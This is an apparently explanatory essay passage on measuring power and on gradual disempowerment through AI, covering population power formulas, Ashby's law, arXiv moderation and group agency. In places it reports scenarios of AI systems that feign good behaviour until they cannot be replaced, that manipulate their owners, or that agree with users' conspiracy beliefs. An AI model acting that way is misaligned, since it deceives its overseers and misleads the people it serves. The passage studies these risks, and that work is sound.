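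William Clare Roberts goes furthest in *Marx's Inferno* (2017), reading Marx as saying that the market impersonally dominates capitalists as well as workers. A landlord who wants to keep rents low may have to raise them to repay a loan, and the lender, like the bank in Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, may be under pressure from its own investors.

A follower of Pettit can object that domination means being subject to someone's will, and a market does not have one. If anything that limits people's choices could dominate them, a flood could too. Hayward's criterion offers a partial answer, because people made the rules of the housing market and could change them, which is not true of floods. But this suggests that the people who could change the rules together hold the power after all. Pettit could accept that if they were organised well enough to act as a group. If they are not, he would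 have to say that the tenants' position is unjust for some reason other than domination, while Gädeke and Roberts can call it domination whether or not those people are organised.

### An axiom named Individualism

The choice between individuals and groups also arises in Heitzig and Potham's formula, which gives a single figure for the power of a whole population. Their first axiom, Individualism, requires this figure to depend only on each person's individual power. Unlike Weber's claim, which is about how to explain power, the axiom is about what to count when judging how much power a population has.

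If I_h is the goal-attainment power of person h, the population's power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h),

where the sum runs over everyone and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the measure opposes inequality. Each person adds a term that is large when they have little power and shrinks towards zero as they gain more. People with very little power therefore dominate the sum.

Suppose four people have 1 bit each and ξ is 2. Each contributes 2⁻², or a quarter, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1, so P is below 0 however much power the other three gain. Even if the other three rose to 10 bits each, taking the simple total from 4 bits to 30, P would still fall.

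Heitzig and Potham intended this. Under one of their axioms, some losses to one person cannot be offset by any gain to another who started with the same power. Replacing this axiom with one under which moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one always raises P leads to the same formula.

The protection weakens as the population grows, unless ξ grows too. If the example had four other people instead of three, raising each of them above 2 bits could outweigh the loss of one person's only bit. In general, the guarantee holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 others. Protecting one of the 3,000 families from any gain to the rest would require a ξ of about 11.6, and protecting one person in a world of 8 billion would require about 33.

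P also falls whenever the population grows, because each new person adds a positive term to the sum. In the example, a fifth person with 1 bit would take P from 0 to −0.32, although nobody else had lost anything. Heitzig and Potham suggest reading P as the negative of a population's disempowerment, and expect problems of population ethics when the measure covers very large groups. Comparisons of P are safest when limited to situations with the same number of people.

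The measure does not depend on who made a constraint. If lifting the ban on flats means the families can attain more goals, their individual figures rise and so does P, whether the ban came from a hostile council or from a rule everyone had forgotten. This fits Hayward's view that limits on people's freedom matter whoever imposed them.

But she also cares about people's capacity to change those limits together, and Individualism can leave that out. Suppose a new law would end the ban if 2,000 of the 3,000 families signed a petition. Each family expects the others not to bother, so the behaviour model predicts that the others will not sign, regardless of what they want. A single family's chance of ending the ban is therefore zero, just as it was before the law. If nothing else has changed, every family's individual power is the same and so is P, even though the families can now end the ban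 together.

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that could register the new law. A modeller could calculate every group's collective power from its ability to attain collective goals, and derive P from those figures instead. This would require many calculations, since even 20 families can form 1,048,575 groups. The modeller would also have to choose goals for each group and decide how its members act together, even if they have never met.

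## How people could lose control to many automated systems

Just as the families in the housing example could gain power by signing a petition together, people could lose power together without any of them deciding to give it up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen through *gradual disempowerment*, the piecemeal replacement of people by AI. Every replacement could be legal, profitable and popular, and no AI would need to deceive its makers or seize power.

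### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that two things keep institutions roughly in line with people's interests. One is explicit control, since voters can remove a government and customers can stop buying from a company. The other is that institutions have needed people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and broadcasters need audiences, so each loses something if it treats people badly enough.

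Suppose taxes on people's work and spending supply 80 percent of a government's revenue. A strike that halts a quarter of this activity costs the government 20 percent of its revenue, so ministers have a strong reason to negotiate. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and people supply only 8 percent, the same strike costs 2 percent. The government can then ignore the strikers with little loss of revenue, even though they have kept all their legal rights.

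The next step in the argument is that institutions that need people less will serve them less well, even if nobody wants this. A company that keeps its human staff out of loyalty may have higher costs than its rivals and then face the kind of selection by competition that Dafoe described. AI may also make institutions better at pursuing goals that were already bad for people, such as keeping viewers watching for as long as possible. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, stresses that the AI systems in this account are following human directions.

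The loss could also become permanent, because by the time people noticed it, the votes, strikes and boycotts they needed to reverse it would no longer have much effect.

### Economy, culture and state

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and many of the workers they displaced moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could do those other tasks too. People would then lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. This loss might be only relative. If households buy 60 units of an economy's output of 100, and later buy 90 units of an output of 500, they are 50 percent richer, but their share has fallen from 60 to 18 percent and most companies now plan for other customers. The loss would become absolute if those customers outbid people for land and energy.

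Ideas and customs have so far needed people to pass them on. A custom that ruined everyone who adopted it would run out of followers, which puts some limit on how harmful a culture can become. That limit weakens if AI writes stories, chooses who sees them and keeps people company. 80,000 Hours imagines media companies using AI to make ever more addictive content, which starts as entertainment and eventually influences politics.

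A state needs people to carry out its orders and to pay for them. The minister in the earlier example could close a border crossing only if 600 of 1,000 officials cooperated. If software ran the barriers, the officials could no longer block a cruel order by refusing it. Oil is a partial precedent for automation's effect on revenue. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil answer less to their citizens, though they dispute how much less.

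Voters have used the state to restrain companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human control in different areas are more likely to reinforce one another than to be corrected in this way. For example, companies that pay most of a country's taxes can press its government for favourable laws and buy the media that voters watch. A government that depends on those companies has a reason to help them automate faster and bring their products into schools. Voters who get their news and advice from AI may then stop objecting to automated government, and customers who let AI do their shopping have less direct say in what companies make.

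### Two earlier accounts

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already described a catastrophe with no sudden takeover. He argued that machine learning is best at goals whose results people can measure easily and soon. A program can try thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and count which ones work. It cannot use the same method to find out whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, a police force could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints.

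This resembles Winner's reverse adaptation, except that software would be searching for ways to improve the numbers. Christiano expected people to notice such failures and correct the measures until the systems became too complicated for humans to reason about. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

The second half of his essay is less like gradual disempowerment. In it, training produces AI systems that seek influence. They behave well while people can still replace them and stop once a crisis has made that impossible.

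Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to continue no matter which agents carry out the steps. One of his examples is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and that walker catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

His main AI example is the *production web*. Companies buy software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, so regulators who judge companies by their benefit to consumers cannot show any harm. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then use up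 things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then changes who does what, but the ending stays the same. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate rather than lose the companies' business to digital currencies, and countries with strict rules lose ground to countries with lax ones. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains, writing as tkgilbert, that a process is "agent-agnostic" when roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than particular agents do.

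The three versions illustrate the claim but are not evidence for it, because Critch wrote the same competitive pressure into all of them. That pressure alone also does not explain why the companies stop serving their owners, since a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate as fully and trade as fast as any other. In the story, they stop because training leaves the software with objectives that nobody can read and that only loosely match what the companies wanted.

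Critch accepts that one could also explain the catastrophe by the combined behaviour of many agents, none of them primarily responsible. This makes it a case of dispersed power, not agentless power. The explanation based on agents suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against harming humanity, while the one based on the process suggests reducing the competitive pressure. He thinks both remedies are probably necessary.

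### Trading programs on 6 May 2010

Interacting programs have already produced an outcome that none of their operators wanted. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) studied the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, using records of every trade by more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before.

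At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought some of these contracts and later began trading them back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 percent rule, that volume would call for the sale of about 2,400 more contracts, even though this trading had absorbed almost none of the earlier ones.

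By 2.45 p.m. the outstanding orders to buy had fallen below 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2.40 levels.

Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts. Their combined holdings did not exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and changed with prices during the crash much as they had before it. So the market failed while these programs were behaving normally, during a sale far larger than they would ever absorb. The study does not establish how much their trading contributed to the fall, because prices and holdings affect each other.

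Critch's idea only partly fits this case. If any one of the 16 traders had been absent, the other 15 would probably have done much the same. But the seller was hard to replace, because its program produced the largest change in any trader's daily position so far that year.

The remedy for the flash crash does not carry over easily to gradual disempowerment either. After the crash, exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes as a five-minute trading halt in any share whose price moves 10 percent within five minutes. Circuit breakers respond only to sudden changes, so a slow loss of influence may never trigger one.

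### People who hand over their decisions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about individuals. The researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values. To protect users' privacy, one AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 percent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard for such a short scale.

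The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, but it appeared in only 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The assistant usually created this risk by agreeing with users, for example when they thought that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. Other users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the answers almost unchanged. Some later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

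The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and had acted against their values in 0.018 percent. They think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development.

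Users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits Oberman's argument that an adviser rewarded for approval may encourage reliance. Among rated conversations, the share with at least a moderate risk also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could be because different people were sending ratings.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish what they measured from gradual disempowerment. Someone who lets an AI write a public comment that misstates their view could still write an accurate one, whereas people who are gradually disempowered lose the means to influence institutions. But the two could be connected. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone before AI competes with anyone directly. If they defer to the AI on questions of value, institutions could drift from human values while people still appear to be doing the work. Two of the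 study's authors were at Anthropic and the other two helped to write the paper on gradual disempowerment, so neither pair is neutral, though their interests probably bias them in different directions.

### Jobs and influence

Employment figures might show the displacement that Kulveit and colleagues predict. Press coverage of the job market in September and October 2026 was mixed. The Burning Glass Institute, a research group that studies labour markets, lists on its *In the news* page an Economist article reporting an AI jobs boom and a Business Insider article about white-collar business thriving while jobs dried up.

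If companies thrive while hiring fewer office workers, that fits the theory but does not show that AI is the cause. Higher interest rates or excessive hiring just after the pandemic could also explain the drop in hiring. A better test would compare similar employers that adopted AI at different times.

Even if AI caused the entire fall in hiring, that would not show that people had lost influence. The theory predicts that companies and governments will give less attention to people they no longer need, and we cannot tell from a fall in hiring whether this has begun.

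### Whether anyone would stay in charge

The owners of AI companies, or the governments that regulate them, might keep control of the AI systems. The danger would then be that a few people gain power over everyone else, which is a much older problem and leaves somebody to hold responsible. Measures that assign a level of power to each agent could in principle distinguish this outcome from gradual disempowerment. Most people's measured power would fall in both cases, but the owners' would rise if power became concentrated and would eventually fall too under gradual disempowerment.

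80,000 Hours describes how owners and officials could lose control as well. A company's board might try to change direction against its AI's advice, only for the share price to collapse because the AI's strategy was better. Ministers might find that they do not understand the systems running a public service well enough to change them. Christiano imagined investors whose companies become increasingly profitable. They try to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

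The board example is the least convincing of these. A board that accepts a lower share price can still change direction, and a majority owner who does not need the money could ignore the share price for years. The ministers have a more serious problem, because no sacrifice will get them what they want until someone understands the system. The two dangers may also come one after the other, since 80,000 Hours itself expects some companies and governments to gain considerable power at first.

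### Whether people would correct the drift

AI might help people notice the problem and solve it. 80,000 Hours lists this as one reason to think gradual disempowerment is less pressing, provided people avoid the other dangers of AI. For example, an honest AI adviser could warn a government that it was becoming too dependent on a few companies. Oberman's index of disempowerment allows for such help by subtracting a credit for a benevolent adviser from the losses that reliance causes.

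Good advice is most useful to people whose mistakes come from ignorance. Even if the lenders in the first example all knew what their shared score was doing to the poor district, any lender that gave it up alone could still lose money. An adviser would have to help them reach an agreement and check that everyone kept to it, which AI might do well. People would also have to want such advice, and companies would have to train AI to give it. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that it sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score.

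Institutions may also adopt AI too slowly for the argument to hold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can spread through the economy only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

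Slow adoption does not by itself change where a society is heading. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated a government that hands more and more decisions to AI. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting automated decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions, including that recovery becomes infeasible below a certain level of capacity, and not from data about any government. Even if the model is right, the extra ten to fifteen years would be valuable if people used them to reform their institutions.

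A different criticism is that institutions never served people very well. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion surveys with what happened to 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They reported in 2014 that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect once they accounted for the views of wealthy people and organised interests. If that is right, most Americans have less political influence to lose than the argument suggests.

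Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people to some degree, and 80,000 Hours points out that people have generally become richer and longer-lived despite wars and pollution. Weak elections may even strengthen Kulveit and colleagues' case. If voting does little to make governments serve ordinary people, then governments' need for workers and taxpayers must explain more of whatever service people do get, and AI would remove that need.

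### Counting AI use

It is hard to test these claims by measuring how much people use AI. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and other areas to track gradual disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed indicators do not separate uses that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. For example, programmers who have AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or may be building things they could not have built before. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the first of Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities is to distinguish AI that augments people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

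Two benefits offices might each use AI to draft 90 percent of their decisions. Staff in one office read and correct the drafts, while staff in the other approve almost everything. An adoption count would be the same for both. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending people drafts that they ought to reject. If an inspector slipped 20 bad drafts into each office's pile, the first office might catch 17 and the second only one. A reader commented on the post that such tests can miss failures caused by an institution's incentives, as when staff spot an error but keep quiet for fear of legal liability. Researchers could also interview users, or test whether those users can predict what a system will do.

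A formal measure can overstate a person's control if it ignores what that person knows. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. If each of 1,024 buttons has a different result, a modeller who knows what they do will calculate the owner's empowerment as log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. But an owner who has to press one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting any particular result. With each result as a goal and ζ = 2, the owner's goal-attainment power is log₂ (1,024 × (1/1,024)²), or −10 bits. An instruction manual would raise goal-attainment power to 10 bits without changing what the buttons do.

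## Requisite variety and the capacity of regulators

Institutions can also lose control of events when these become more varied than the institutions' responses. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how much variety a regulator needs. He used "regulator" to mean anything that holds an outcome steady against disturbances, such as an automatic pilot, an air conditioner or a skilled hunter who keeps himself fed in lean times.

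### Ashby's law

Suppose a cold spell lowers a room's temperature by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees from its usual 20. Turning on the heater adds 2 degrees.

| Effect of the cold spell | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| No drop | 20 | 22 |
| 1 degree | 19 | 21 |
| 2 degrees | 18 | 20 |
| 3 degrees | 17 | 19 |

The owner sees the weather and then picks a setting. If she leaves the heater off in the two mildest cases and turns it on in the two coldest, the room is at 20, 19, 20 or 19 degrees, so four disturbances lead to only two outcomes. She cannot reduce the outcomes to one, because each column lists four different temperatures. Any one temperature appears at most once per column, so with two columns at most two of the four disturbances can lead to it.

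The same reasoning works for a table of any size. With r disturbances and c responses, at most c disturbances can share an outcome, so at least r/c outcomes must remain. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R),

where V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the variety of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, in bits. Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*. For the heater, it gives a minimum of 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

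The proof assumes that one response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. This assumption fails in one of Ashby's exercises, in which a butler expects one of three dinner guests but does not know which. Mr A would accept sherry or wine, Mrs B gin or brandy, and Mr C sherry, brandy or red wine. The butler has whisky, gin and sherry, but he needs only the gin and sherry to satisfy any of the three, because sherry suits both men. If each response can bring k disturbances to the same outcome, the minimum falls by a further log₂ k bits. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the systems theory website Principia Cybernetica, calls this *buffering*. A tortoise's shell buffers bites and blows alike, whereas a fencer without armour has to parry each thrust differently.

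The law of requisite variety is a theorem about tables, so experiments can test whether a given table describes the world but cannot refute the law itself. The law also gives only a minimum number of outcomes, which a regulator may not be able to reach. If turning on the heater added 50 degrees, the owner would still have two responses but could not reduce the number of outcomes below four.

### Improving and still falling behind

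Suppose a food safety agency faces 16 kinds of contamination and has 4 responses. It can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 4, or 2 bits of variety. New suppliers and ingredients then raise the number of kinds to 256, and the agency doubles its responses to 8. The minimum is now 32 outcomes, or 5 bits, so the agency has less control over the results despite having more responses.

Suppose the public can tolerate only 4 of the outcomes. Each tolerable outcome can occur at most once per response, so the original agency could have dealt with up to 4 × 4 = 16 kinds of contamination, which was all of them. The improved agency can deal with at most 8 × 4 = 32 kinds, which leaves at least 224 with intolerable outcomes. It would need 64 responses to cover them all. An agency can lose control in this way even if nobody takes power from it or wants less safe food.

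### What a regulator has to know

Responses are of little use to a regulator that cannot tell which disturbance it faces. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd calculated how much such knowledge can be worth. *Open-loop* control acts without observing the system, while *closed-loop* control, or feedback, observes it first. They proved that

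ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

Here ΔH(closed) is the amount by which feedback reduces uncertainty about the system, ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible without observing it, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller C. A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, summarizes the result as at most one bit of improvement for each bit of information.

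Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and a caretaker who can't see it has a button that switches its state. Pressing the button blindly leaves the lamp as uncertain as before, so ΔH(open) is 0. A sensor that is right 90 percent of the time supplies 0.53 bits of information about the lamp. If the caretaker presses the button whenever the sensor reads "on", the lamp ends up off 90 percent of the time, and the uncertainty falls by the same 0.53 bits. A button that always turned the lamp off would remove the whole bit without a sensor. This would be an example of buffering, since one response turns two states into the same outcome.

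The bound applies to a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the version for a series of actions as very weak, because it guarantees only that some strategy stays within the limit. It leaves out the connection between earlier measurements and the present action. An agency that inspects the same factories every year builds up knowledge of them, so it may be able to achieve more than the information from its latest visit indicates.

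### Steady outcomes and empowerment

Ashby judged a regulator by how little an observer could learn from its results about the disturbances acting on it. He imagined testing two water baths for a day against similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose temperature record gives no clue to the heat or cold that reached it. A perfect regulator therefore keeps the outcome constant, whereas empowerment counts the different outcomes an agent could produce.

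One of Ashby's games illustrates how a regulator can do well by both standards. An opponent picks a row, and the regulator sees this choice before picking a column.

| Opponent's choice | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator that wants outcome *a* can always get it, but it could also hold the outcome at *b* or *c*. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, even though its results never vary. If the opponent chose a row at random and the regulator had to choose a column without seeing it, every column would give *a*, *b* and *c* equally often, and the regulator's empowerment would be 0.

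People can also enjoy a steady outcome without having any power over it. Tenants whose landlord has locked the thermostat at 20 degrees may never be cold, but they have no empowerment over the temperature.

### Filters and accountability sinks

The British management theorist Stafford Beer applied Ashby's law to companies and governments. He thought a regulator with too little variety could reduce the variety coming in or amplify its own. In 1971 Chile's government hired him to help manage its newly nationalised industries. He designed a system called Cybersyn, in which factories sent in production figures by telex and software reduced the variety reaching officials by picking out the unusual figures. During a strike by lorry owners in October 1972, the telex network also gave officials more ways to respond, since they could use it to learn where supplies were short and direct the lorries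 that were still running.

A benefits office reduces incoming variety when it replaces interviews with a form. If the form sorts 256 kinds of hardship into 8 categories, the office learns at most 3 of the 8 bits needed to identify a claimant's kind of hardship. This simplification is sensible if everyone in a category needs the same help. If they don't, the office no longer learns about differences that still affect the claimants.

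Dan Davies, an economist who draws on Beer's work, described a more serious problem in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In what he calls an *accountability sink*, decisions follow a rule that nobody within reach of the affected people can change. In 1999, for example, the Dutch government ordered the destruction of 440 squirrels that had arrived without the right papers. Staff of the airline KLM at Schiphol airport, who had no authority to alter the order, put the animals through a shredder.

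An accountability sink cuts off the feedback that might have corrected a bad rule. Suppose a traveller loses her seat on an overbooked flight and the clerk cannot change the booking. Whether she pleads, shouts or goes home quietly, she gets the same seat on tomorrow's flight, so her empowerment over when she flies is 0. This still isn't agentless power, because somebody wrote the airline's rule and could rewrite it. Such rules also have legitimate uses, such as preventing clerks from selling exceptions.

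### Two papers a month

The website arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to screen them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. If each paper needs one yes-or-no judgement, the moderators had to supply up to 40,363 bits of information that month, nearly twice as many as two years earlier.

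Boboris explains that before AI, people could write papers only so fast, and moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond that practical limit. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation tools, so arXiv is reducing the variety it faces while trying to amplify its own.

Submissions still rose, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4 percent more than in September, or about 1 percent more per day because October is longer. Submissions had grown by an average of nearly 3 percent a month over the previous two years, so we can't tell from a single month whether the limit slowed the growth.

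The limit may be easy to get round. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. A team of ten could still post 20 papers a month. The limit also ignores quality. Avasthi (2026) objects that even rejected papers count towards it, and that the pace of published science now depends on how much time volunteers have rather than how much science people are doing.

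arXiv had already tried to filter papers by content. It began to require that review articles and position papers in computer science pass peer review elsewhere first. The Decoder explains that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth checks of its own, so the rule in effect borrows the capacity of other people's reviewers. Authors who submit unchecked AI output also risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. One sign that moderators look for is a reference to a paper that does not exist. This is quick to verify, but it will not catch an invented result with genuine references.

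### Losing control when nobody gains it

The flood of papers weakened arXiv's control over what it publishes, but no AI gained control of arXiv. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that, more generally, people can lose control without an AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must require some action, so nobody controls the sunrise, however reliable it is.

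On this account, control has four conditions. The controller must be able to set and change goals, which a deadlocked parliament cannot do. The controller also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A bus company that plans its routes from its app's data has a faulty loop if elderly passengers do not use the app. The third condition is requisite variety, and the fourth is that the goals of the parts fit those of the whole. The fourth condition fails if, for example, a delivery company pays drivers a bonus for each barcode they scan at the right address, and a driver scans the parcels but keeps them.

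These conditions can conflict. If the company fixed every driver's route, the drivers would follow its plan more closely but could not respond when snow closed a road.

Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, which is what a system can do, from *effective variety*, which is what it will do. A heater whose owner saves fuel by never running it at full power has more intrinsic than effective variety. Empowerment is closer to intrinsic variety, while goal-attainment power is closer to effective variety because it depends on the behaviour model. Chin and colleagues hold that a system needs enough effective variety to be in control, since unused abilities do not counter disturbances.

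AI can add disturbances, as when courts receive faked evidence that is easy to make but hard to check. It can also leave an organisation with fewer responses to disturbances. The payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. The assistant answered routine questions quickly, but service got worse in unusual cases, and Klarna started hiring people again.

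Watson and Brezovec, building on Luhmann's work, argue that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it, which would mean there was no control to lose. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who understands a system well enough to reliably get the results they want by disturbing it does have control, though it is imperfect.

A more serious difficulty is that Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets a goal determine what counts as plausible and reliable. A group could abandon every goal that AI had put out of reach, reliably achieve the few that were left, and still count as in control. Chin and colleagues recognise a loss if a new goal undermines a higher one, as when someone who wants a peaceful society is drawn into an extremist group online. But under their definition, there may be no loss if people's highest goals shrink too. Empowerment would still fall if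 people could bring about fewer outcomes, because it does not depend on what they want.

### Relying on a few similar models

Chin and colleagues also argue that humanity, which they treat as a single entity, loses variety when many organisations rely on a few similar AI models. They cite an estimate that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. They worry that models with similar designs and overlapping training data will share blind spots, whereas many separate human decision-makers make more varied mistakes.

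Suppose ten banks use ten different fraud filters, and a new kind of fraud has a 10 percent chance of getting past each filter, independently of the others. On average the fraud gets into one bank, and the chance that it gets into all ten is one in ten billion. If the banks all use the same filter, the average is still one, but there is a 10 percent chance that the fraud gets into all ten, which would leave customers with no safe bank to move their money to.

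A shared filter might be better than the ten it replaced. If it had only a 1 percent chance of failing, the average number of banks failing would drop to 0.1, but there would still be a 1 percent chance that all ten failed at once. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is for ten banks to fail together than separately. Market share is only indirect evidence of shared mistakes, since two companies can use the same model with different data and checks, and rival models can have the same flaw. Chin and colleagues propose duties for AI companies that increase with their importance to society, much as the largest banks already have to hold extra capital.

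### Counting variety, and AI on the regulator's side

Variety is much harder to count in society than in a table. arXiv's moderators faced 40,363 disturbances in September 2026 if we treat every paper as unique, but only two if we sort papers into sound and unsound. On the second count, a moderator who can accept or reject papers has enough responses but lacks information about which papers are sound. In that case, Touchette and Lloyd's bound describes the problem better than Ashby's law. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, suggests that applying the law to institutions or whole nations is "more art than science".

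AI can increase regulators' capacity as well as the variety of disturbances they face. If it had given the food agency 64 responses by the time there were 256 kinds of contamination, the minimum number of outcomes would have stayed at 4. Software could check whether every reference in every arXiv submission exists. Software is less useful where checking takes far more work than producing the material, an imbalance that Chin and colleagues think AI has made worse.

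A regulator that depends on AI may also lose some of its own abilities. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers removed it without warning. They then solved 57 percent of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73 percent. If an agency's staff lost skills in the same way and its AI then failed, the agency could have fewer effective responses than it had before adopting AI.

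## Measuring the power of humanity as a group

Chin and colleagues treat humanity as a single entity that can have or lose control of events. An agent-indexed measure can do the same, since its formula can be applied to a set of agents as well as to one. But the result means little unless the members of the set can act together roughly as the formula assumes.

### When a group is an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the best-known conditions for a group agent in *Group Agency* (2011). *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2016) summarises these as having beliefs or other representations of how things are, preferences or other motivations, and the capacity to process both and act on them. A company can meet these conditions through its accounts, its targets and its board.

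A group's beliefs can't simply be whatever most of its members believe, as the example of a three-judge court shows. The defendant is liable if and only if a contract forbade an act and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
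| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. They prove that no rule for combining judgements can do all of the following: work for any consistent set of individual judgements, always give a complete and consistent result, count everyone equally, and settle every proposition in the same way from members' judgements on that proposition alone.

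List and Pettit think groups should give up the last requirement. The court could vote only on the two premises and derive the verdict from the results, which would make the defendant liable. It could also vote on the verdict alone, or have different judges specialise in different premises.

In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgement on a proposition cannot generally be a function of its members' judgements on that proposition. Suppose that in a second case Judge 1 again answers yes to everything, while Judges 2 and 3 answer no to everything. The judges' views on liability are the same as before, one yes and two noes, but a court that votes on the premises now finds the defendant not liable. The verdict still depends entirely on the judges' views, but on their views about the whole case and not just about liability.

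Critics reply that we can't explain such verdicts without looking at individuals' strategies. In the first case, Judge 2 could get the defendant acquitted by pretending to think the contract allowed the act. This is a good reason to keep individuals in the explanation, but the court would still have a verdict it could apply consistently in later cases.

Pauer-Studer has a different objection, that a voting procedure cannot by itself create a group agent. A group needs reasons for choosing one procedure over another, and those reasons come from its purposes and principles, so a court and a sports club might need different procedures. On this view, humanity would need some shared understanding of its purposes before it could choose how to decide.

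### Humanity and the ozone layer

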